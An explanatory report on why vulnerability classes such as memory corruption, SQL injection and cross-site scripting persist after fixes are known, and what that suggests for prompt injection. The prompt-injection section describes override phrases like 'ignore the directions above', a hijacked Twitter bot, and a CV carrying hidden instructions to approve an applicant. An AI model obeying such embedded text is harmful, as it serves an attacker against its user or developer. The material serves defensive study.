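# How long vulnerability classes persist after fixes are known, and what that suggests for prompt injection

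## What it means for a class of vulnerability to persist

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner does not want, such as reveal a customer list or run the attacker's code. Many vulnerabilities are one-off mistakes, but others belong to a few recurring types, some of which have stayed common for decades after engineers learned how to prevent or at least limit them. Programs written in C and C++ still read and write memory they should not touch (memory corruption), web applications still run text typed by visitors as if developers had written it (injection flaws), and people still enter their passwords on forged login pages (phishing). Prompt injection, an attack on software built around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, joined these types in 2022. Most of the evidence on how long such a problem lasts comes from the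 older types. People who call a vulnerability "persistent" can mean different things, so this evidence has to be read carefully.

### Classes and single flaws, fixes and mitigations

A vulnerability class is a kind of flaw with one root cause. SQL injection, for example, arises when a developer builds a database query by inserting a visitor's input directly into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gives the textbook example of a program that writes `select * from users where username = '`, adds whatever the visitor typed, and closes the quotation mark. An ordinary name returns the matching record, but `'; drop table users;` closes the quotation mark early, and the database executes the rest as a second command, which deletes the table. Any program that builds its queries this way has the same flaw.

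A single flaw is one occurrence of a class in one product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of flaw, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual ones. One CWE entry can lie behind many CVE records, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE list. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Attackers used flaws of this class in one file-transfer application to hit thousands of organisations, which prompted *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A patch for that application fixed those flaws but not SQL injection flaws in other vendors' code.

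A fix removes the root cause, so the attack cannot work where developers apply it. The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the developer sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's input separately. The database then treats the input as a value, whatever characters it contains. A mitigation makes an attack harder or less damaging but leaves the cause in place. For example, some developers still build commands by joining strings and try to strip dangerous characters from the input first. CISA and the FBI describe this as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. Mitigations can still be very valuable. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes how, over about two decades, attacks on software went from easy buffer overruns to complex and expensive chains of several exploits.

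Agencies use "remediation" and "mitigation" differently. CERT/CC, the security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses "remediation" for eliminating a vulnerability and "mitigation" for reducing its impact while it remains, whereas CISA and the FBI call even parameterised queries a mitigation. In practice, remediation and mitigation differ in how well they hold up against a patient attacker. Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that if he had a protection against SQL injection that worked in 99% of cases, it would only be a matter of time before someone found an input that got through.

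### Three intervals

Persistence is how long a vulnerability class stays common or exploitable after a fix or mitigation for it becomes public. Long persistence may come from any of three delays, which have different causes.

One delay is the time between the first description of a class and a working fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s. In 2004 MySQL, a widely used database, added prepared statements, which make parameterised queries possible. Mitigations often appear early in this period, but a class can persist for years before anyone has a fix.

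The next stage is the time from the fix to its adoption as the default. A secure default is a safe way of building that developers get without choosing it. Until one exists, every developer has to know about the danger and remember it every time. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, about six years after MySQL users had the fix, and he credits a decade of breaches with bringing about better defaults. Yet in March 2024, CISA and the FBI were still urging software makers to give their programmers libraries that make the safe method the default.

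How long developers take to adopt a safer method depends partly on how hard it is to adopt. NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* scores common countermeasures from 1 to 3 on each of cost, how widely developers understand them, and technical feasibility, so totals can range from 3 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). Checking input scores 3. Adopting a vetted library or framework, the route for SQL injection, scores 6. Choosing a different programming language scores 8, the highest on the list, and is the only top-level countermeasure the NCSC names for use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back. The scores are the analysts' own reading of the literature, but the ordering is hard to dispute.

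The last delay is the time between the introduction of a new default and the disappearance of the systems built before it. A new default applies to what developers write next. The NCSC scored countermeasures on the assumption that a team builds them in from the start, and it warns that cost and difficulty rise dramatically for anyone who retrofits them. It also cites an estimate that the source code in systems doubles every 3.5 years on average. At that rate, code older than a new default would be a quarter of the total after seven years even if nobody removed any of it. The share of old code can therefore fall quickly while all of it is still there for attackers to find.

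These delays also start again with each new kind of product. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, drew on MITRE's work with more than 25,000 recorded flaws to describe seven phases that products tend to go through. Early on, researchers find obvious flaws in central features such as the login box. Developers rush out patches that protect one input but leave nearby inputs open, then add filters that catch only the most common form of an attack. Later they go through the code systematically and remove the common types of flaw, leaving only rare or novel ones. In 2007, high-profile web servers had reached the last phases, while much internet telephony software was still in the first or second. Christey also listed 13 flaws that he called unforgivable because they were so well documented and easy to find, including SQL injection through a login form. According to the NCSC, most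 of the 13 still exist in some form.

### Five measures of a class

Claims about whether a class of vulnerability has declined are based on one of five measures, and the same events can raise some of these measures and lower others.

A class's share is the proportion of all flaws that belong to it. If a company finds 100 flaws in a year and 70 of them are memory corruption, that class's share is 70%, close to what Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have reported for their own products.

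| | Memory flaws | Other flaws | All flaws | Share of memory flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| All flaws halve | 35 | 15 | 50 | 70% |
| Only the other flaws rise | 70 | 70 | 140 | 50% |

Suppose a company has 100 flaws, 70 of which are memory flaws. If every kind of flaw halves, the company has prevented 35 memory flaws, but their share is still 70%. If memory flaws stay at 70 while the others rise from 30 to 70, the share drops to 50%, and a headline could report a sharp fall in memory corruption even though the company has not prevented any.

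Count, the number of flaws in a class, avoids that problem but has others. Christey warned in 2007 that totals of published flaws depend on researchers' skill, how openly vendors disclose, the biases of tools and advances in analysis. High-profile software attracts the best researchers and so accumulates the longest record. Counts also depend on how flaws are catalogued. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that records for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a script in another visitor's browser, rose by over 3,000 in a year, and those for SQL injection by almost 1,000. MITRE attributes the increases partly to growth in the whole catalogue and partly to changes in scoring and gaps in the previous year's classification.

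A class's rank is its place in an ordered list, such as MITRE's annual Top 25, which combines how often a weakness occurs with how severe its flaws are on average. Cross-site scripting held first place through that rise of 3,000 records, and it would presumably have held it through a modest fall. In OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a list from a web security non-profit, injection dropped from third to fifth place, mainly because misconfiguration and software supply chain failures moved above it. A rank can also shift when only the counting method changes. In 2025, MITRE stopped counting narrow weakness types under broader ones. As a result, improper privilege management, a broad type, was ranked on 219 records instead of the 633 it would have had under the old method, and it fell off the list.

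A high rank also doesn't mean that attackers exploit a class often. The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have demonstrably exploited. In the 2023 ranking, which the NCSC reproduces, the top class was writing outside the intended area of memory, which had 70 entries in KEV. Cross-site scripting ranked second but had 4 entries.

Prevalence is the share of systems affected. OWASP asked its contributors, who supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications, how many applications they had tested and how many had at least one instance of a given weakness. An application with 4,000 instances therefore counts the same as one with four. This avoids a distortion in raw counts of instances, which arises because human testers tend to note a repeated flaw once while automated tools report every occurrence. The measure still covers only weaknesses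 that the tests can detect, in applications that somebody chose to test.

Density is the number of flaws per amount of code, usually per thousand lines. The NCSC collects estimates for software defects of every kind, security-related or not: 0.5 per thousand lines in both 1986 and 2004, 0.76 in 2014 and 1 in 2019. It calls the rate constant over the past 20 years, though by its own figures the rate doubled between 2004 and 2019. Density matters because code grows. If the company with 70 memory flaws had a million lines of code, its density was 0.07 per thousand lines. If the code then doubled while the number of flaws stayed at 70, the density would halve to 0.035.

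Some apparent disagreements between experts come from this choice of measure. David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, which is a claim about prevalence in one kind of system. CISA and the FBI call it a prevalent class, but their evidence is its rank on two MITRE lists for 2023, so both statements can be true.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, a language model follows an instruction contained in the text it is processing, against the wishes of its user or developer. The attack is possible because developers join their own instructions and somebody else's text into a single string, the prompt. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside told GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, to translate a sentence into French, and the sentence was itself an order to ignore the directions above and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even when the prompt warned it that the text might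 contain tricks. Within days, users had hijacked a recruitment startup's Twitter bot and got it to threaten the president. On 12 September Willison, a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, which also exploits the joining of instructions and data in one string. He hoped for a similar remedy, with one channel for instructions and another for data, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models.

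The attacker does not need access to the AI system. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, and it is more serious when the model can send messages or run commands, because the attacker may then be able to use those tools. Prompt injection entered the CWE list in November 2024. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, however, indirect injection may have a different root cause, which leaves some doubt whether prompt injection is one class or two. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists only 19 flaws. The newest, from August 2026, is in a set of Amazon tools for AI agents, where injected text could get past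 the consent check on a command-line tool. The count includes only registered flaws, so it does not show how many deployed applications an attacker could hijack.

There are broadly three views on how long prompt injection will last. The first is that it will repeat the decades-long course of earlier classes, with companies putting language models into most of their software before they learn to do so safely, a wave of breaches following, and good practice spreading slowly afterwards. The second is that it will always be a risk to manage, because current models have no internal boundary between instructions and data and so have nothing to fix in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. The third and most hopeful is that it will decline once safe designs become the default, with ordinary software around the model restricting what the model can do after it reads untrusted text.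 These views can overlap. For example, David C warns of the wave and recommends the safe designs in the same post, and he expects some risk to remain even where developers adopt them.

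## Decades with partial defences: memory corruption at Microsoft and Chrome

Memory corruption is the strongest evidence that a well-understood vulnerability class can last for decades. Security specialists described the problem in 1972, an attacker used it against thousands of machines in 1988, and in 2019 it still accounted for about two thirds of the flaws Microsoft fixed. Software companies spent much of that time adding mitigations rather than fixes.

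### How the attacks work

In C and C++, the programmer decides how many bytes to reserve for a piece of data and when to release them, and neither language checks that later reads and writes stay inside the reserved space. Memory mistakes are dangerous because of how computers are designed. According to Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a course page from 2026, code and data share one memory, and the basic design has no hardware tag that distinguishes instructions from a user's input.

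The classic attack is the buffer overflow, which Aleph One explained with a short C program in *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* (1996). When a program calls a function, the processor stores a return address, the location of the instruction to run once the function has finished. It stores this address on the stack, the region of memory that holds the working data of functions in progress, near the function's own buffers. Aleph One's function has a 16-byte buffer and copies a string of about 255 characters into it without checking the length. The extra characters overwrite the memory beyond the buffer, including the return address. When the function ends, the processor jumps to whatever address is now stored there. If the string is all As, that address is invalid and the program crashes. An attacker instead fills the buffer with machine instructions and replaces the return address with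 the buffer's address, so the program runs those instructions.

Weston's 2016 talk *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* breaks a use-after-free, which involves no overflow, into three steps: the program creates an object, deletes it, and later uses it through a pointer (a stored memory address) that nobody cleared. Between the second and third steps, the attacker gets the program to put other data in the freed space. C++ objects often contain the address of a table of their functions. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) explains that when a program calls a function through the old pointer, it reads the attacker's data as the address of that table and jumps where the attacker wants.

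These mistakes can be very hard to see in real code. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* includes a use-after-free from its Edge browser. The program took a pointer to a buffer that belonged to a JavaScript object, converted a second value into a number, and then used the buffer. The conversion could run JavaScript from the web page that made the browser release the buffer before the program used it. Microsoft's testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) did not detect the flaw.

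### The public record and the mitigations

*Memory Corruption Attacks* (Meer, 2010) begins its timeline with an October 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. The study describes an operating system that did not properly check the addresses users supplied, so a user could inject code and take control of the machine. The wider public learned of the problem on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm. It spread partly through an overflow in fingerd, a network service that told callers who was logged in to a machine and did not check the length of their requests. *The Internet Worm Project* (Spafford) reports that the worm reached thousands of machines and disrupted their normal work for many days. In November 1996, the hacker magazine Phrack published Aleph One's step-by-step tutorial, so anyone who wanted to understand the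 cause or the attack has been able to do so for almost thirty years.

Four mitigations followed. Meer's timeline supplies the dates for the first three, and Weston's talk those for the fourth.

| Mitigation | First public release | First published way round it | Microsoft's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | December 1997 | December 1997 | February 2002 |
| Non-executable memory | by August 1997 | August 1997 | August 2004 |
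| Address randomisation | July 2001 | July 2002 | January 2007 |
| Control Flow Guard | November 2014 | by 2016 | November 2014 |

Ways to bypass each of the first three defences had been public for years before Microsoft shipped its own versions. Microsoft still gained from shipping them, because a bypass usually requires more skill or a second flaw.

A stack canary is a value that the compiler places between a function's buffers and its return address. The program checks the value before the function returns and stops if it has changed. This catches the overflow in Aleph One's example, because the copied text has to overwrite the canary to reach the return address. It does not catch a write that lands directly on the return address, which can happen when an attacker controls the array index the program writes to. It also does not stop a use-after-free. One day after Crispin Cowan announced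 StackGuard, the first canary system on Meer's timeline, Tim Newsham suggested on the same mailing list that attackers could target other variables on the stack or get the program to leak the canary's value.

Non-executable memory adds the kind of tag the original design lacked. The operating system marks areas that hold data, and the processor refuses to run anything stored there. Attackers can no longer supply their own instructions, so they reuse the program's. Solar Designer, who wrote an early version for Linux, got past it himself by pointing the return address at a function in the standard C library. Others chained together short fragments of existing code, a method known as return-oriented programming. In 2005 Matt Miller and Ken Johnson showed how to jump into the Windows functions that turn the protection off, and both later worked on defences at Microsoft. According to Szekeres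 and colleagues, nothing can stop the attack at the point where the reused code runs, because the processor must be free to run the program's own code.

Address randomisation tries to stop the attack one step earlier by placing code and data at unpredictable locations, so the attacker does not know which address to write. A 2004 paper on Meer's timeline showed that 32-bit machines had few enough possible locations for an attacker to find the right one by guessing. The more general weakness is that memory errors can also let an attacker read memory, and one leaked address is often enough to work out the others. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that combined such a leak with code reuse, against products including Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash. Five of the six used scripts running inside the target, which let the attacker read the leaked address and build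 the rest of the attack on the victim's machine.

Before a program calls a function through a stored address, Control Flow Guard checks that the address belongs to a function the program may call in this way. If it does not, the program ends. According to Weston, the check does not protect return addresses, lets attackers call legitimate functions at the wrong moment, and, for compatibility, does not block calls into software compiled without it. Protecting return addresses needed new hardware, which Intel was still designing when Weston spoke.

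None of the four defences stops an attacker who changes only data. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a variable called `isAdmin` to record whether the user is an administrator. An overflow that changes this variable gives the attacker administrator powers, even though the program runs only its own code in the intended order.

Stronger protections did exist. SoftBound, a research system, records the memory each pointer may use and checks every access against that record. Its designers proved formally that it detects every out-of-bounds access, but it slowed programs by 67% on average. Szekeres and colleagues found that protections that slow programs by more than roughly 10% rarely reach production systems. Even with address randomisation, most Linux distributions at the time randomised only the location of libraries and left the main program at a fixed address,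 because moving it reduced performance by about 10%. Protections also have to work with old libraries that nobody can recompile.

In *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (2026), Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert call the contest between attackers and defenders "far from resolved" and describe the same cycle of defence, bypass and stronger defence. They point out that researchers took more than a decade to show that randomising the location of code could not by itself stop attackers from reusing it. They also report that Nvidia's graphics processors, which now run much of the world's AI software, still lack basic protections that ordinary processors have had for over twenty years. This fits Christey's observation that each new kind of product repeats the mistakes of earlier ones.

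### The 70% figures

Since 2004 the Microsoft Security Response Center has assessed every flaw reported in the company's products. In February 2019 Miller, by then an engineer there, presented the root causes of 12 years of patched flaws at a conference in Israel. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports his main finding, that memory safety problems caused around 70% of them. His data covers flaws that Microsoft fixed and gave a CVE number, sorted by the year of the patch. The percentage counts minor and severe flaws equally and leaves out flaws that nobody reported.

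Slides by Miller (2020) extend the data to 2019 and break it down by root cause. Heap corruption here means damage to the memory that a program requests as it runs, as opposed to the stack. The totals and shares below come from adding up his categories.

| Flaws fixed by Microsoft | 2006 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack corruption | 31 | 11 |
| Heap corruption | 37 | 130 |
| Use-after-free | 10 | 98 |
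| Other memory flaws | 11 | 215 |
| All memory flaws | 89 | 454 |
| All other flaws | 39 | 216 |
| Share of memory flaws | 70% | 68% |

The share varied from year to year with no clear trend. By the same breakdown, it fell to 56% in 2011, rose to 84% in 2014, and then fell over the next four years. Looking at only a few of these years could mislead a reader about whether the problem was getting better or worse.

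The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Google's Chrome browser, found a similar share. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that around 70% of 912 high- or critical-severity security bugs were memory flaws. The count starts in 2015 and covers bugs that affected the Stable channel, the version ordinary users run. News reports such as Slashdot's *Chrome: 70% of All Security Bugs Are Memory Safety Issues* appeared in May 2020, so the period is about five years. Half of the memory flaws, or somewhat over 300, were use-after-frees.

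Microsoft's figure covers flaws of every severity across many products, while Chromium's covers only serious flaws in one. Miller's slides also list estimates for other software, including 66% for Apple's iOS 12, 72% for macOS 10.14 and about 90% for Android. Their estimate for high-severity flaws in Chrome is about 60%, ten points below Chromium's own figure, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on which flaws are counted. Much of this software is written in C or C++, so the figures do not describe software in general. Web applications, for example, mostly use languages that manage memory automatically.

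The way people look for flaws may also raise the share of memory errors. Fuzzing, one of the most productive methods, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records the crashes. Memory errors often cause crashes, so fuzzing finds them more readily than flaws such as a mistake in deciding who may see a file. The share among all flaws, found and unfound, can't be measured directly, but it could be lower than 70%.

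More recent material from both companies fits these figures but does not update them. Google (2022) sorted 100 recent high-severity Chrome flaws by cause and by the part of the browser they affected. Use-after-free was the largest group in the browser process, which an attacker has to reach after breaking into the sandboxed process that displays web pages. Hughey, Mothe and Yuen said in a 2023 talk, *An Insider's Perspective on Integer Overflow Vulnerabilities*, that Microsoft had seen hundreds of integer overflows over the past few years. An integer overflow happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it, which can make the program reserve too little memory.

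### Why the share stayed flat

In Miller's data, memory flaws and other flaws both grew about fivefold between 2006 and 2019, so memory flaws' share of the total barely changed. Microsoft was writing more code each year and, according to its *A proactive approach to more secure code*, using more open-source software. If programmers keep writing C++ and making mistakes at the same rate, new code adds new flaws to replace the patched ones. Miller counted flaws by the year they were fixed, so his figures don't separate newly introduced flaws from those that were years old. But his slides include one example of a new flaw, which he introduced himself. He added it to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2016, and Microsoft fixed it in 2019, by which time he had been studying attacks on memory flaws for well over a decade.

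Tools and training did not prevent such errors. In July 2019 Gavin Thomas, a manager at the Response Center, described what Microsoft's developers already had. Static analysis tools took a month or two to learn. Fuzzing produced "haystacks of crashes" that somebody had to sort through. There were also coding guidelines, code reviews and courses, and the editor underlined suspicious code in red. All of this depended on developers, whose main job was to build features, noticing a security problem and acting on it each time.

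Safer ways of writing C++ had the same weakness. A feature called `span` checks that accesses to a list stay within its bounds, but C++ does not use it by default. In another Edge flaw that Microsoft describes, the program correctly checked a position in some text, ran code that could change the text's length, and then wrote to the old position. Moving the check closer to the write fixes the flaw, but someone tidying the code later could reopen it.

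Stack corruption did become rarer. It accounted for 31 flaws in 2006, a quarter of the total, and 11 in 2019, less than 2%. Canaries cannot explain the decline, because they make a stack overflow harder to exploit but leave the flaw in the code. Better tools and habits probably explain part of it, since overflows like the one in Aleph One's tutorial are among the easier errors to spot.

Use-after-frees in Miller's data fell by about half, from 183 in 2015 to 93 in 2016. In July 2015 Microsoft had added MemGC to its browsers. When browser code deletes an object, MemGC wipes it but does not release the memory until no pointers to it remain. The timing suggests that MemGC worked, although Microsoft also removed many old features from Edge that summer, which would have reduced flaws too. Heap corruption flaws more than doubled between 2015 and 2019, from 59 to 130, so the drop in use-after-frees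 barely changed the overall share of memory flaws.

### Fewer flaws exploited

The share could also stay flat despite a great deal of progress, because the number of memory flaws matters less if attackers can no longer exploit most of them. Microsoft's own data offer considerable support for this. Weston counted flaws that let an attacker run code on a machine or gain extra rights there, and how many of them attackers were known to have exploited within 30 days of the patch. The percentages are calculated from his counts.

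| | 2006 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | 121 | 218 | 414 |
| Known to be exploited within 30 days | 24 | 61 | 18 |
| Share exploited | 20% | 28% | 4% |

The number of flaws almost doubled after 2010, while the number exploited fell by about 70%. The fall in the number exploited is stronger evidence of improvement than the fall in the share, because the share also falls when the number of flaws rises. According to BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019), Miller's later figures put the share at 2–3%. Internet Explorer shows the same pattern. In 2013, attackers used eight zero-days (flaws Microsoft had not yet patched) in the browser, and its users faced a known zero-day attack on 135 days. In 2015, there was one, and users were exposed for six days.

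Microsoft attributes much of the decline to mitigations such as address randomisation, and another analysis by Miller supports this. Duo, a security company, reports that he examined zero-day attacks on Windows between 2015 and 2019 and found that only about 40% worked against the latest version. Most of the remaining attackers were well resourced. MacSurfer's *Microsoft: Improved security features are delaying hackers from attacking Windows users* reports his finding that 90% of the zero-days used against Microsoft products in 2018 were part of targeted attacks by state espionage groups. Worms such as Nimda and Sasser, which spread through Windows machines in the early 2000s, had become rare. Miller also thought that many criminals had moved to phishing and other tricks that offered a better return, which would mean that some of the harm had moved with them.

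All of these figures depend on somebody noticing the attack. Stone (2020), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days, warned that nobody knows what fraction of zero-day attacks defenders detect, so a change in the number detected does not show whether attackers are using zero-days more or less often. An attack on one diplomat's laptop is less likely to be noticed than a worm that infects thousands of machines, so as attackers moved from worms to targeted attacks, a growing part of their activity probably dropped out of the data.

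My best reading is that ordinary Windows users became much safer from memory corruption, while people whom governments wanted to spy on gained less, perhaps much less.

Keeping these gains also took constant effort. Chromium's developers assume that their code contains memory flaws and confine it in sandboxes, separate processes with few rights, so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot control the whole machine. They write that this huge effort allowed them "just" to stay ahead of attackers and that they are reaching the limits of sandboxing. Each extra sandbox needs its own process, and on Android extra processes cause the system to close other apps and tabs. Ben Hawkes, who then led Project Zero, made a similar judgement in response to Miller's 2019 talk. He thought that progress in browser mitigations had stalled and that attackers were ahead for the time being. He was most struck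 by Microsoft's acceptance that mitigations and sandboxes could not solve the problem alone.

### Microsoft's case for safer languages

In 2019, Microsoft engineers concluded that the programming language had to change. Thomas argued that a memory-safe language moves the burden of security from the many developers who build features to the few who build the language. Ryan Levick and Sebastian Fernandez said it was nearly impossible to write memory-safe code at scale in traditional languages. They advised developers to use C# or F# wherever possible. These languages check memory accesses as the program runs and use a garbage collector, which frees memory automatically once nothing refers to it. For software that needs the speed and control of C++, they recommended Rust, which does most of its checks before the program runs.

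Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) sets out three options: make C++ safer at compile time, make it safer but slower, or use another language. The Chrome team would have preferred the first but found that C++ "just isn't designed that way", so it pursued the other two. One result was MiraclePtr, which stops freed memory from being reused while a pointer to it may still exist. This prevents attackers from exploiting use-after-free bugs in the code it covers, but it uses extra memory, which is scarce on many phones.

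Neglect therefore only partly explains the delay in adopting safe languages. Most languages in use were already memory-safe by 2019, but garbage collection made them unsuitable for much of the code in operating systems and browsers, where these flaws matter most. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues had dismissed a general rewrite as unrealistic, citing billions of lines of existing C and C++ and the need for low-level control. For most of its history, memory corruption in this kind of software had no practical fix. If prompt injection turns out to have none either, memory corruption is a closer precedent for it than a class whose easy fix went unused. Google has since written much of Android's new code in safe languages, and memory corruption has declined there.

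Changing languages gradually creates its own difficulty, because the old and new code have to run in the same program for years. Jacobs and colleagues describe research by Mergendahl and others on C and C++ programs that were protected by control-flow checks and partly rewritten in Rust. In the mixed program, a flaw in the remaining C++ let an attacker overwrite a function address that belonged to the Rust code, where no control-flow check applied, and take control of the program. Either protection would have stopped the attack if it had covered the whole program.

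## Decades with a complete fix: SQL injection and cross-site scripting

Unlike memory corruption in operating systems and browsers, SQL injection had a simple and nearly complete fix before most web developers had heard of the attack. It still spent many years at or near the top of rankings of web flaws, so it did not persist for lack of a fix. Cross-site scripting, a related flaw, also has a fix, but developers have to apply it in many more places and in several different forms.

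### One query, attacked and repaired

Phrack, the magazine that had carried Aleph One's tutorial two years earlier, published the earliest well-known description of SQL injection on 25 December 1998. In it, rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, used the example of a web page that looks up people in a phone directory. The visitor types a name, and the page places it between two quotation marks to make a query:

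`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name='rfp'`

Suppose the visitor types `rfp' select * from table1 --` instead. The page builds the query in the same way, and the result is:

`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name='rfp' select * from table1 --'`

The quotation mark after `rfp` ends the name early, so the database reads `select * from table1` as a second command. The two hyphens make it ignore the rest of the line, including the leftover quotation mark that would otherwise cause an error. Microsoft SQL Server 6.5, the database in the article, ran both commands.

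The attacker doesn't need a database password, because the page logs in with its own. The extra command travels over the connection the page already uses, so a firewall doesn't block it. Many pages would display only the original command's result, but rain.forest.puppy pointed out that SQL Server could email the extra command's result to any address.

An obvious defence is to change the dangerous characters. One of Microsoft's page formats, IDC, already doubled every quotation mark a visitor typed, so the database read it as an ordinary character inside the name. This stopped the attack above but did not protect numeric fields, because numbers in SQL need no quotation marks. If the page searches for `phone=5551212`, an attacker can type `5551212 select * from table1`, which contains no quotation marks to double. Such gaps are typical of mitigations that depend on the developer foreseeing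 every form of the attack.

A parameterised query removes the cause of SQL injection. The developer writes `SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name = ?`, and the database interprets this as one search of one table before it receives any input. The page then sends the attacker's text, `rfp' select * from table1 --`, separately. The database looks for a person with that whole string as a name and finds nobody. If the parameter must be a phone number, the same text causes an error because it is not a number.

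The question mark can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so software that lets visitors choose which columns to see still has to build part of the query from text. OWASP's *A03:2021* (2021) describes this as a common issue in report-writing software. A developer can handle it by comparing the visitor's choice with a fixed list of permitted names.

Developers can also undo the protection by joining strings at a later step. A stored procedure, a routine kept inside the database, may receive input safely as a parameter and then join it into a new command. OWASP gives another example from Hibernate, a widely used Java library with its own query language. Some developers trust Hibernate to make their queries safe and join a visitor's text into that language instead of SQL, which brings the flaw back.

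### A fix older than the attack's first description

The Phrack article described both the attack and the fix. In it, rain.forest.puppy told developers to double the quotation marks in text, to check that numbers contained only digits, and, "best of all", to avoid raw SQL and pass the visitor's input as parameters to stored procedures.

The tools for this were already in use. Hamilton and Cattell (1997), in *JDBC*, set out the standard way for Java programs to use databases almost two years before the article, and it included prepared statements and input parameters. They modelled it partly on ODBC, an older Microsoft interface with a similar feature. Microsoft's *SQLBindParameter Function* documents a function that attaches a value to a marker in an SQL command, introduced in ODBC 2.0 to replace one from version 1.0. None of this was designed as a defence against SQL injection. Hamilton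 and Cattell described a prepared statement as a pre-compiled command, and their discussion of security was mainly about which databases a program downloaded from the internet could contact.

Parameters were an ordinary programming feature, so developers could ignore them. A stated design goal of JDBC was to let a program pass any string to the database as a query, so a developer who joined a visitor's input to a command got a working page and no warning. The typical database code that rain.forest.puppy reproduced joined input to commands in this way.

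Microsoft also could not solve the problem by patching SQL Server. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy reported the behaviour to the company, which replied that it was not a problem. SQL Server was doing what its designers intended when it ran two commands from one line, though the reply looks foolish now. The mistake was in the code of each website, so thousands of developers had to learn about it and correct their own pages.

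Many developers hadn't heard of SQL injection. Litchfield's paper for the Black Hat security conference a few years later, *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, showed how an attacker could work out the structure of a database from its error messages, get past login pages and change records. He wrote that the flaw was "all too common" and blamed developers for not understanding the problem or not knowing about it at all.

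Some developers also had to wait for the fix, which reached users of MySQL, a popular database among small websites, only in 2004. David C places the peak in attacks around 2010, about six years after the MySQL version and at least 13 years after the Java version. Both are long delays for a fix that adds perhaps a line or two to each query.

### Why cross-site scripting is harder to fix

Cross-site scripting has the same root cause as SQL injection, but the program that misreads the input is a visitor's browser. *Top 10 2007* (van der Stock, Williams and Wichers, 2007) describes it as sending a user's data to a browser without checking it first. Suppose a discussion site displays each comment as `<p>COMMENT</p>`. If an attacker posts a comment with code between `<script>` and `</script>`, the browser of anyone who opens the page runs the code as though the site had written it. According to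 OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004), the script can show false content on the page or take the visitor's session token, the value that keeps a person logged in. The attacker can then use the token to act as that visitor.

The basic remedy is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, with harmless codes. The site sends `&lt;` in place of `<`, and the browser displays `<` without treating it as the start of a tag. Escaping solves the problem completely for a comment between two tags.

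A web page also contains web addresses and JavaScript, the browser's programming language, each with its own special characters. The table shows what happens when a developer uses the same HTML escaping everywhere, replacing angle brackets, ampersands, and single and double quotation marks.

| Where the visitor's text goes | Example | What still works for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Between two tags | `<p>TEXT</p>` | Nothing |
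| In an attribute without quotation marks | `<img src=photo.jpg alt=TEXT>` | A space, then `onload=` and some code |
| In the address of a link | `<a href="TEXT">` | `javascript:` and some code, which runs on a click |
| In code inside an attribute | `<button onclick="greet('TEXT')">` | An apostrophe, which ends the name early |

The last case is unsafe even though the developer has escaped the apostrophe as `&#39;`. The browser converts this code back into an apostrophe when it reads the attribute, then runs the contents as JavaScript. The apostrophe ends the text `'TEXT'`, as it did in the phone directory, and the browser runs what follows. The developer needed to escape the text for JavaScript first, then for HTML.

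MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025* reflects this variety, with a general entry for cross-site scripting and separate entries for basic script tags, scripts in attributes and invalid characters in identifiers. SQL injection is mostly one mistake with one remedy, whereas developers who escape output by hand to prevent cross-site scripting have to choose the right escaping for each place in a page.

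Cross-site scripting can also occur in many more places than SQL injection. A small web application might run a few dozen database queries but display names, comments, search terms and file names on hundreds of pages, and failing to escape text in one place is enough to create a vulnerability. The developer who writes a page may not know where its text came from. For example, a customer's name might enter through a registration form, sit in the database for months, and then appear in a staff tool whose developer assumed that everything in the company's own database was safe.

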